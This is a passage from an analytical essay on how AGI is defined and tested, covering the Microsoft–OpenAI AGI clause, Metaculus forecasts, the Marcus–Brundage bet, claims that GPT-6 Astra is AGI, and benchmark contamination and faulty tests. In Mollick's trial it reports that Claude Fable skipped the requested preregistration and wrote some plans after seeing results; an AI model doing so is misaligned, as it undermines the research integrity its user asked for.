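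Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so a machine that never failed a variation of a test could meet them even if Searle was right. A machine might not meet them if it relied on the numbers that stand for colours when it should have used the positions of objects, because it would make mistakes as soon as somebody renumbered the colours.

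## Thresholds written into a contract, forecasting questions and a bet

Microsoft and OpenAI tied money to AGI in a contract, the website Metaculus asked forecasters to predict when it would arrive, and two commentators bet on it. They all had to write down in advance what would count as AGI, because the outcome depended on the definition.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to Huxiu, OpenAI had insisted that Microsoft would immediately lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. OpenAI had promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity, and the condition was meant to stop it from becoming one company's property. But the charter's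 phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague to establish when AGI had arrived, and OpenAI stood to gain from its own board's decision.

The two companies later agreed on a threshold that was easier to measure. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information about an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Huxiu describes this as a second trigger added to the board's declaration. If so, the board could still have declared AGI without the profits.

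Accountants can check profits, so this test would have made a premature declaration harder. But it's a poor test of general intelligence. A system that only designed drugs might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do any job might earn very little if several rivals sold equally good systems at cost. The test also depended on the *ability* to generate profits, so the companies could still have argued over a sales forecast.

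In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That access would have expired in 2030 even without verification. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, so it would have lost much less than under the original condition.

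The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in a year, a verdict of AGI at the start of that year instead of the end would still have saved OpenAI $10 billion. The announcement didn't name the experts or give the definition of AGI they would apply.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April they amended the agreement again. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026).

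Neither announcement mentions AGI, so the end of the clause is an inference, though a safe one. Willison and The Verge both read the wording that way. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept. The companies may have had many commercial reasons for the change, but one effect is that the payments now end on a set date.

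### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus collects and combines predictions from the public. It asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general AI" and, in a separate question, the first "general AI". Each question has four criteria, and a single system has to meet them all, not a collection of specialised programs. The criteria below come from an older version of the first question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and from a copy of the second on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

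| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask hard questions |
| Exam | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a question set by Hendrycks and colleagues |
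| Language or code | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using a robot body |
| Median forecast, June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Median forecast, late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

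Models have largely surpassed the first three criteria for weakly general AI. Some have passed as human in short typed conversations, some have reached about 90% on Winograd schemas, and some have solved mathematics much harder than the SAT's. But the limit of nine SAT exams in the training data is hard to check, because developers seldom publish that data. Data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than nine, so a strict judge could disqualify every leading model for a reason that has little to do with its ability.

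The remaining criterion involves *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that Operator, OpenAI's early computer-using agent, already met the intent of this criterion. The author had Operator play a simplified platform game instead. Operator worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool, but it got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see itself climbing. The author told it to keep pressing "up", and it finished the game within a minute. This is weak evidence, since the author had made the game easier and supplied the crucial advice. If forecasters could replace a criterion with its intent, people who wanted the question to resolve would usually find a reason to do so.

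The exam and programming criteria have probably also become much weaker evidence of general AI, because models now do well on written tests of this kind. The two-hour conversation and the model car are much harder. The judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments had at most 15 minutes and were mostly amateurs, and none of the tests of office work or software involve a robot.

### Why the two forecasts are three years apart

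In Metaculus's late-October figures, general AI comes three years and two months after weakly general AI. Most of this gap presumably comes from the criteria, which are the only difference between the two definitions. The model car requirement is probably the biggest cause. A system that could do any job at a computer but couldn't control a robot arm would not meet the definition of general AI.

Requiring every criterion also makes the forecast date later. If four criteria each had an independent 80% chance of being met by 2030, the chance of meeting all four by then would be only 41%. If two had already been met, it would be 64%. The slowest criterion matters most, so a forecast for "general AI" may mainly reflect how soon forecasters expect progress in robotics.

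Forecasters give one date for the whole list of criteria, so their forecasts don't show how many months each criterion adds. The dates also depend on how fast they expect progress to be. In June, Metaculus's two medians were about four years and eight months apart. The gap then shrank by a year and a half in four months, apparently without any change to the criteria.

Some forecasters may also be responding more to the names than to the criteria. On a separate Metaculus question about how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, the median answer is 28 months. Counted from September 2027, that is January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Different people answered these questions, and medians don't have to add up. Still, few forecasters can believe that superintelligence will arrive before general AI, though they might believe that it will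 arrive before a robot can build the model car, as the criteria for general AI require.

The forecasts have moved in both directions. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in early 2020, but that month passed without a resolution. The median was April 2027 in an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). By June 2026 it was June 2028, although models had improved a great deal in between. The date may have moved later because developers had little incentive to work on an old Atari game.

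In late October, forecasters put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of these forecasts may be out of date. But the rules backdate the answer to when developers first described the successful system, so a forecaster could reasonably expect an existing system to qualify.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, Marcus cited the bet's criteria when he disputed Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

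If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. Each also pledged to donate his own amount even if he wins, so the winner in effect decides where $22,000 goes. At these odds, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early forecast by 54 people gave him a 17% chance of winning.

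In the table, the last column is an estimate based on published results. The bet's judges have until after 2027 to decide.

| Task | Human standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel, reading between the lines | Ordinary adult | Probably achievable |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
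| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Plausible, but not shown |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | The very best | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The very best | Not shown |
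| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The very best | Open to argument |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | The very best | Close |

The evidence on video games is good but incomplete. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can learn small, unfamiliar games. It has also finished *Portal*, a commercial puzzle game, in about 24 hours of play for less than $600, according to Notebookcheck. The game paused whenever Astra was processing, so the run didn't test real-time play. *Portal* came out in 2007, and Astra's training data may have included descriptions of its puzzles.

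Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that, in a 141-hour test, Astra also got further in *Minecraft* than any earlier AI system. Then a monster blew up the chest containing its best equipment, and Astra did little but farm potatoes for several hours. A judge could fairly say that Astra had mastered the basics, but the bet requires that in "almost any" new game, and two famous games are a small sample.

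The words "reliably" and "bug-free" may make the programming task harder than it sounds. In a staff note from METR (2026), the author had Claude Opus 4.6 write text versions of two card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*. Both were mostly playable but somewhat broken. In July the author examined one of them again and found further faults that an experienced player might notice only after a while. Judges who spent an afternoon with such a program might wrongly pass it. Opus 4.6 has since had stronger successors, but judging their code is still a problem.

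For legal briefs, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes an executive at Harvey, a legal AI company, who said Astra approached legal work like "a discerning lawyer". His remark came from OpenAI's own launch announcement and doesn't show that the model never invents a case.

On proofs, OpenAI says that Astra formalized and verified a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and in September the AGI Society said it was still subject to independent scrutiny. If the solution holds up, Brundage could argue that it also counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus could reply that solving a known problem, however hard, isn't the "paradigm-shifting" science that the bet requires.

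That argument could decide the bet. If AI manages all six tasks at the ordinary and expert levels and also converts the proofs, it will have completed seven. For Brundage to win, it would still have to produce a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery, and most people can't produce any of these.

### Precise criteria and broad ones

A system can meet precise criteria without being general. A developer could build one that plays *Montezuma's Revenge* and assembles model cars but might be useless at anything else the developer hadn't prepared it for. Requiring a single system rules out the crudest version of this, but that system can still have had separate training for each criterion. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the Metaculus question about general AI resolving because of something the market's creator would not call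 AGI. The worry behind the market is reasonable, but the figure deserves little weight because the market is tiny and one person's opinion settles it.

Marcus and Brundage avoided this by choosing broader tasks, which need judges. Both men must agree on the judges, who can consult anybody and take months to decide. A task counts even if nobody has attempted it, as long as it would be feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This is fair to Brundage, since it's possible that no company cares about Oscar-calibre screenplays, but the judges may have to decide whether AI could do a task that nobody has tried to make it do.

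Even a forecast that looks easy to score can need someone to decide whether it came true. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August, after models had proved dozens of obscure theorems, it first concluded that the prediction had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous on a second look.

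Metaculus needs judges too, despite its precise criteria. If the answer to its first question is disputed, the question's author and two AI experts vote. A "confident credible statement" from a system's developers can also be enough, but someone has to decide whether the developers are credible.

People can also revise a threshold. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it from arbitrary proofs to those that rely on results already in computer-checkable libraries. An AI would pass by converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The change made the task clearer and probably easier, but a system that converted 95% of such papers correctly would still have only a 36% chance of passing.

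### Moving the goalposts

Optimists about AI often accuse sceptics of changing the criteria for AGI as systems improve, while Forrester, a consultancy, accuses the industry of extending the definition for years. Forrester calls Astra AGI, though "barely competent", because it says Astra meets a definition that Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Forrester deserves credit for sticking to its published definition, but that doesn't show the definition was demanding enough.

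Metaculus's first question is better evidence for the accusation. The older version asked about "Artificial General Intelligence", without the word "weakly", and described its criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person. A system that met those criteria would have counted as an AGI under the old wording, but would now count only as "weakly general". Metaculus had already acknowledged in the older version, though, that the bar was arguably lower than that of a related question.

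ARC-AGI-3 is open to a similar complaint. ARC Prize's caution about Astra's score looks like a retreat to anyone who has read only Semafor's report that the test would provide a warning when true AGI arrived.

When a machine passes a test, sceptics can answer, as Chollet did about chess, that the test turned out to be a bad sign of general ability in machines. That answer is weak if the only evidence against the test is that a machine passed it. If a sceptic accepts tests that can count against AGI but none that could establish it, no test result could prove them wrong.

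Sceptics sometimes make the standard easier to meet. Marcus's earlier lists included physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but he and Brundage left these out of their bet because advances in hardware were hard to predict. This change and the narrower proof task made the bet easier for Brundage to win. Optimists who want to announce AGI can also change the standard, by choosing a definition that today's best model already meets.

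The bet limits how far either man can do this. Marcus agreed in writing that eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" part of AGI. If the judges award Brundage eight, Marcus will have to accept them as strong evidence or explain what he got wrong in 2024.

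## GPT-6 Astra and the claims that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but unlike Marcus and Brundage, they did not write down in advance what would count against them. Anyone who wants to check their claims therefore has to choose a test. The AGI Society checked GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted both claims, against a long list of tests that researchers had already proposed.

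### What Brockman and Huang said

On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, company president Brockman told a press briefing that he expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about that time, adding, "I think it might be about this model." He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

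Greg Brockman hedged his claim that AGI had arrived. He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

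Brockman supported his claim by saying that models were now solving "unsolved 100-year-old math problems" and could speed up the economy and help people in their private lives (Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* has the fuller quotation). He particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would. He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, rather than in the single big moment he had once predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

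Brockman came closest to a criterion in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the real question was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and that it didn't matter whether it did so by changing its network or writing notes to itself. An examiner could turn this into an adaptability test, but Brockman didn't say how much a system should learn or how fast. He also said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". Researchers could check that with a survey, but it would be the kind of opinion poll that Turing thought absurd.

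Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and said that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips, with 400,000 more to come. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre, who had called its Texas site "the birthplace of AGI". NVIDIA had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang therefore had a good commercial reason to make the claim, though that does not make it false.

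Huang had also said in March that AGI "has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). OpenAI released Astra more than five months later, so if he was right, AGI arrived before Astra.

Accounts differ on whether Brockman used a definition of AGI. The Next Web says he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" and attributes it to the company's charter. The charter instead refers to economically valuable work, and the remarks reporters quoted don't include the phrase. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that AGI was at best "a very poorly defined term".

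### The AGI Society's examination

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published its examination on 10 September. The society collected the published evidence on Astra and compared it with proposals that go back to Turing, but ran no new tests.

Besides the tests described in earlier sections, the list includes the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which a machine must improvise solutions from the objects it finds, and the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically and is meant to suit agents of any level or speed. The society also lists benchmarks for Atari games, robot control, automated scientific discovery and driving, including comparisons of Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. Most of these were never meant as tests of AGI, and a person can have general intelligence without being able to drive. But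 the list shows that Astra has no results for much of what people do.

The AGI Society labeled the imitation game and the Lovelace test "prior GPT evidence" because the results came from earlier OpenAI models. The other rows in the table below group tests by the results available in September 2026.

| Proposed test | Evidence on Astra | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Direct: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | ARC Prize (independent) |
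| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | Direct: 97.6% | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, with tools | Direct: 57.2% | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, work at a command line | Direct: 57.9% | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench | Direct: 72.6%, 59.3% and 41.4% | OpenAI |
| Imitation game | Earlier GPT models only | – |
| Lovelace test | Earlier GPT models only | – |
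| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Partial, with no ruling yet | – |
| Coffee test, robot control and driving | None | – |
| Robot student and employment tests | None, though the work benchmarks are indirect evidence | – |

Only one of the direct results comes from an independent tester. OpenAI's own scores may be accurate, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

GPT-4.5's ability to pass as human doesn't show that Astra can too. Developers don't train every new model to be better at everything, and a model trained mainly to do office work could well be worse at small talk. Somebody would have to run the experiment again with Astra to find out.

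### Whose proof was it?

The most striking achievement OpenAI announced that month, the proposed Navier–Stokes solution, may not count as evidence about Astra. The company disclosed the solution within days of the two claims and said it came from a more capable internal model. Astra formalized and verified it. The AGI Society therefore warns that abilities demonstrated across several AI systems are not necessarily Astra's.

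This matters because most definitions of AGI describe a single system. A university may employ a brilliant mathematician and a brilliant surgeon without employing anyone who can do both jobs. When Brockman said that "these models" were solving old mathematical problems, he was describing what OpenAI's models could do collectively, which is a weaker claim than that one of them is generally intelligent.

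OpenAI hadn't released a product that combined the two models. If it did, it could argue that the combined product was the system to judge, and that seems fair. Astra does deserve credit for turning a long proof into a form that a computer can check, which is hard work. Axios reports that Astra also helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, but "helped" is too vague to show how much of the improvement was Astra's.

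### What independent evaluators found

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Astra set a record on the index and made a small gain on Epoch's collection of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

A record score shows that Astra did better than earlier models, but not whether it did well enough to count as AGI. Models that keep improving may eventually reach AGI, but judging whether one has requires a minimum score, and neither Brockman nor Huang set one.

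Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks commercial models. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, got the same score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher.

The separate results are more useful than the total because they show that Astra got better at some kinds of work and, if Artificial Analysis is right, worse at others that an office worker also has to do. On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, Astra ranked well below where Sol had. It also did worse than Sol on tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. OpenAI's own figures show improvement in computer use. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes a task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

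Even measurements of the same fault can differ enormously. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, down from 12.2% for Sol, while Artificial Analysis found a rate of 51%, down from 92%, as Live Science notes. The two tests must have been measuring different things. Both showed an improvement, but a buyer would learn very little from either figure about how often Astra would make something up.

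### How researchers responded

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He was confident that someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra fails at. He thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it has to be general.

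Walsh's prediction is easy to check, and he is probably right. How much it matters depends on the definition of AGI. One trivial failure would refute the claim that Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities, but it would hardly affect the claim that it matches most of them. People also fail at tasks that other people find trivial.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions. In Information Age, she asked why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence, since it leaves out care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. She also asked which humans the phrase "generally smarter than humans" refers to, at which tasks, and with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. If so, nobody can say that Astra *isn't* AGI either, so her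 argument is a better reason to reject the announcement than to assert the opposite.

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". This seems right as a description of the post, since Huang mentioned only the number of chips and no test result.

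*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, makes Marcus's broader case. It argues that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility, which it treats as central to AGI. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly answer this objection, because the games were unfamiliar and the testers were independent. But the games are still a benchmark, and showing flexibility outside benchmarks requires testing a model on real, untidy work.

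### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick assessed a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in One Useful Thing. Unlike Brockman and Huang, he began by defining AGI, as a system that matches most human experts across the majority of intellectual work that can be done on a computer. He concludes that Fable is "almost" there and calls it "jagged AGI", meaning that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

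Apart from the business plan described earlier, his trials included these:

| Task | What Fable did well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a small USB keyboard into a games console | Worked out how to control the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt | Nothing that he reports |
| Recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | Covered 35 major works, with no major errors that he or other AI models could find | The first version was joyless and the second childish, and it interpreted poems without considering what Auden had said about them |
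| Find an open question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper on it | Chose a good question, found the data and designed the analysis | The paper was 182 pages long, and Fable never preregistered the study |

For the paper, Fable studied what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity didn't show matching changes, which suggests many of the extra companies did little. Mollick thinks the paper is close to a real contribution. The paper grew long because Fable answered each criticism from its AI reviewers with a new analysis and never cut anything.

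He says that Fable's weaknesses are now problems of taste and judgement rather than simple errors. Fable could fix the problems in the literature course within minutes once he complained, but it didn't detect them on its own. He admits that he sometimes couldn't tell whether the fault lay with the model, his instructions or a difference in taste.

The missing preregistration looks like a more ordinary failure. Mollick explicitly asked for preregistration, which means publicly committing to hypotheses and methods before seeing the results, so that researchers can't adjust them afterwards. Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. That would be a procedural error for a human assistant too, whatever their taste.

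Mollick's comparisons also fall short of his definition. He rates the paper above what he would expect from second-year PhD students, and the business plan as good work for a team of MBA students, but neither group consists of experts. He chose the tasks himself, nobody graded the results blind, and no human has fully checked the paper. This makes his test a much weaker measurement than GDPval. But he asked for whole projects with loose instructions, as an employer might, and he described where he had to step in, which a benchmark score leaves out.

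### The verdict under each definition

The claim that AGI has arrived is easiest to defend if AGI just means breadth of ability, as it did for Legg and Goertzel. Astra can do advanced mathematics, learn small games, operate software and format a legal contract. But ChatGPT was already broad in 2023, when the Google DeepMind researchers rated it "Emerging AGI", the lowest of their levels, so by this definition AGI arrived years before Astra. To reach the next level, "Competent", Astra would have to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and no published result covers enough tasks to show that it does.

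OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Astra's gains in computer use are progress towards this, especially towards autonomy. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step business workflows, and it fell in the GDPval ranking. The evidence doesn't support the claim that AGI has arrived under this definition. It supports the claim even less under Gubrud's older definition, which includes replacing people in tasks such as running a mine.

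The evidence that Astra is AGI is strongest under ARC Prize's definition, since an independent tester found that it learned unfamiliar games using fewer actions than the median human on nearly every level. But the definition covers any skill that a person can learn, and ARC Prize has not called Astra AGI. It is unclear whether Astra meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because they have apparently not published its ten scores. The most important of these would be long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. Brockman told Stratechery that letting a model write things down works "unreasonably far", but an examiner who took the notes away might still find that the model had remembered nothing.

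Mollick's definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, which makes it one of the easier definitions to meet. He still said only "almost", and he was judging a model that came out more than two months after Huang's post.

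## How test scores mislead, and what is done about it

Most of the published scores for GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI, but a score can mislead even when an independent tester reports it honestly. The tester's harness, treatment of cheating and rule for partial credit can each change the score a lot. The tasks may also be faulty, or the model may have seen them before. The best measurements of these two problems come from programming benchmarks, because engineers can read each task and check whether its scoring is fair.

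### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, and it soon became a standard measure of coding ability. Each task comes from a real fault reported in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fault was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the fault is gone and the rest of the program still works.

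AI companies train models on public code, which may include the original repair for a test task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. It had 15 turns to draw out details that it hadn't given them. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini did so when GPT-5 had given it only a task's identification number.

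The Opus example is weaker. Opus quoted several lines of Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the original repair deleted those lines, and GPT-5's question had already described the behaviour that the repair stopped. The lines were in Astropy's public code before the repair, so Opus could have known them without seeing the repair.

There is better evidence that memory raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests needed a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 included it because it recalled that Django, the web framework involved, had added the parameter in about version 4.1.

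Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best score on the benchmark had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory may not explain all 31, since a model can sometimes guess what a hidden test checks, but an effect of this size could easily be mistaken for half a year of progress. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting scores. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the audit showed that models remembered some tasks but didn't measure how much of each new model's gain came from remembering them.

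### Tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that had given a model trouble. Still, 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If correct fixes always failed those tasks, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could honestly gain only 2.7 more points.

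In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the description didn't specify. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for changes that the description didn't mention. One task, for instance, was based on a programmer's fix for three faults, but it described only one of them and tested all three. Three experts had reviewed every task before the benchmark came out but missed these problems.

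OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit of that benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken.

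The faults don't all bias scores in the same direction:

| Fault | What happens | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are too strict | Correct work fails over a detail that nobody specified | Too low |
| Description is incomplete | Tests enforce requirements the model couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Description is misleading | The model follows it and fails | Too low |
| Tests check too little | An incomplete repair passes | Too high |

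The engineers named tests that check too little as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Subtracting these leaves roughly a quarter of all tasks with faults that should lower scores. If correct work always failed those tasks, no model could honestly score above about 77%, but the best score was 80.3%. Either the reviewers were too harsh, or models passed some of the unfair tasks by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

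Unfair tests also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A model that has memorized the original code has little advantage over one that can write its own when the task is fair, but it is much more likely to pass when the task is unfair. Unfair tests can therefore rank a less capable model first, even though they lower scores on average.

Mathematics benchmarks have errors too. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems. A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, because correct solutions are marked wrong and a model gets credit only if it gives the same wrong answer. Astra got its 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4, so comparing that score with scores on the original problems may exaggerate how much models have improved.

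A few faulty questions can affect comparisons between models with similar scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the top 15 models were as little as three percentage points apart on tests of professional work such as tax and mortgage processing. On a 200-question test, three percentage points equals six answers.

### Training towards a test

A developer can raise its model's score on a test without training it on any of the test items. Suppose an exam consists of 200 secret tax returns, and everybody knows they come from salaried employees. The developer can invent a hundred thousand returns of that kind and train the model on them. This isn't contamination in the ordinary sense, because none of the exam has leaked, and keeping the items secret doesn't prevent it. The model does become good at salaried employees' returns, but its score doesn't show that it can handle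 a shipping company's.

*ARC Prize 2025* calls this kind of overfitting a new form of contamination. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that it can happen by accident. For example, the model that used the puzzles' colour code unprompted could have learned it from ordinary web pages about ARC.

But companies had a reason to care about these scores. In a review of 2025, ARC Prize noted that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC-AGI results in the documents released with their models. When the review came out in December 2025, the top verified score for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was 37.6%. Nine months later, Astra scored 95%. Outsiders can't tell how much of that rise came from training on similar puzzles.

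ARC Prize recommends making private items different in kind from any public examples. The tax examiners would publish salaried employees' returns for practice and then set shipping companies' returns in the exam. This makes drilling less useful, but it also makes the exam harder for honest developers, and the examiners have to keep finding new kinds of item. There is no sharp line between drilling and teaching. A developer who trained a model on every sort of tax return would be both preparing it for the exam and making it a better accountant.

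### Reporting only the best result

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased versions of a model and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

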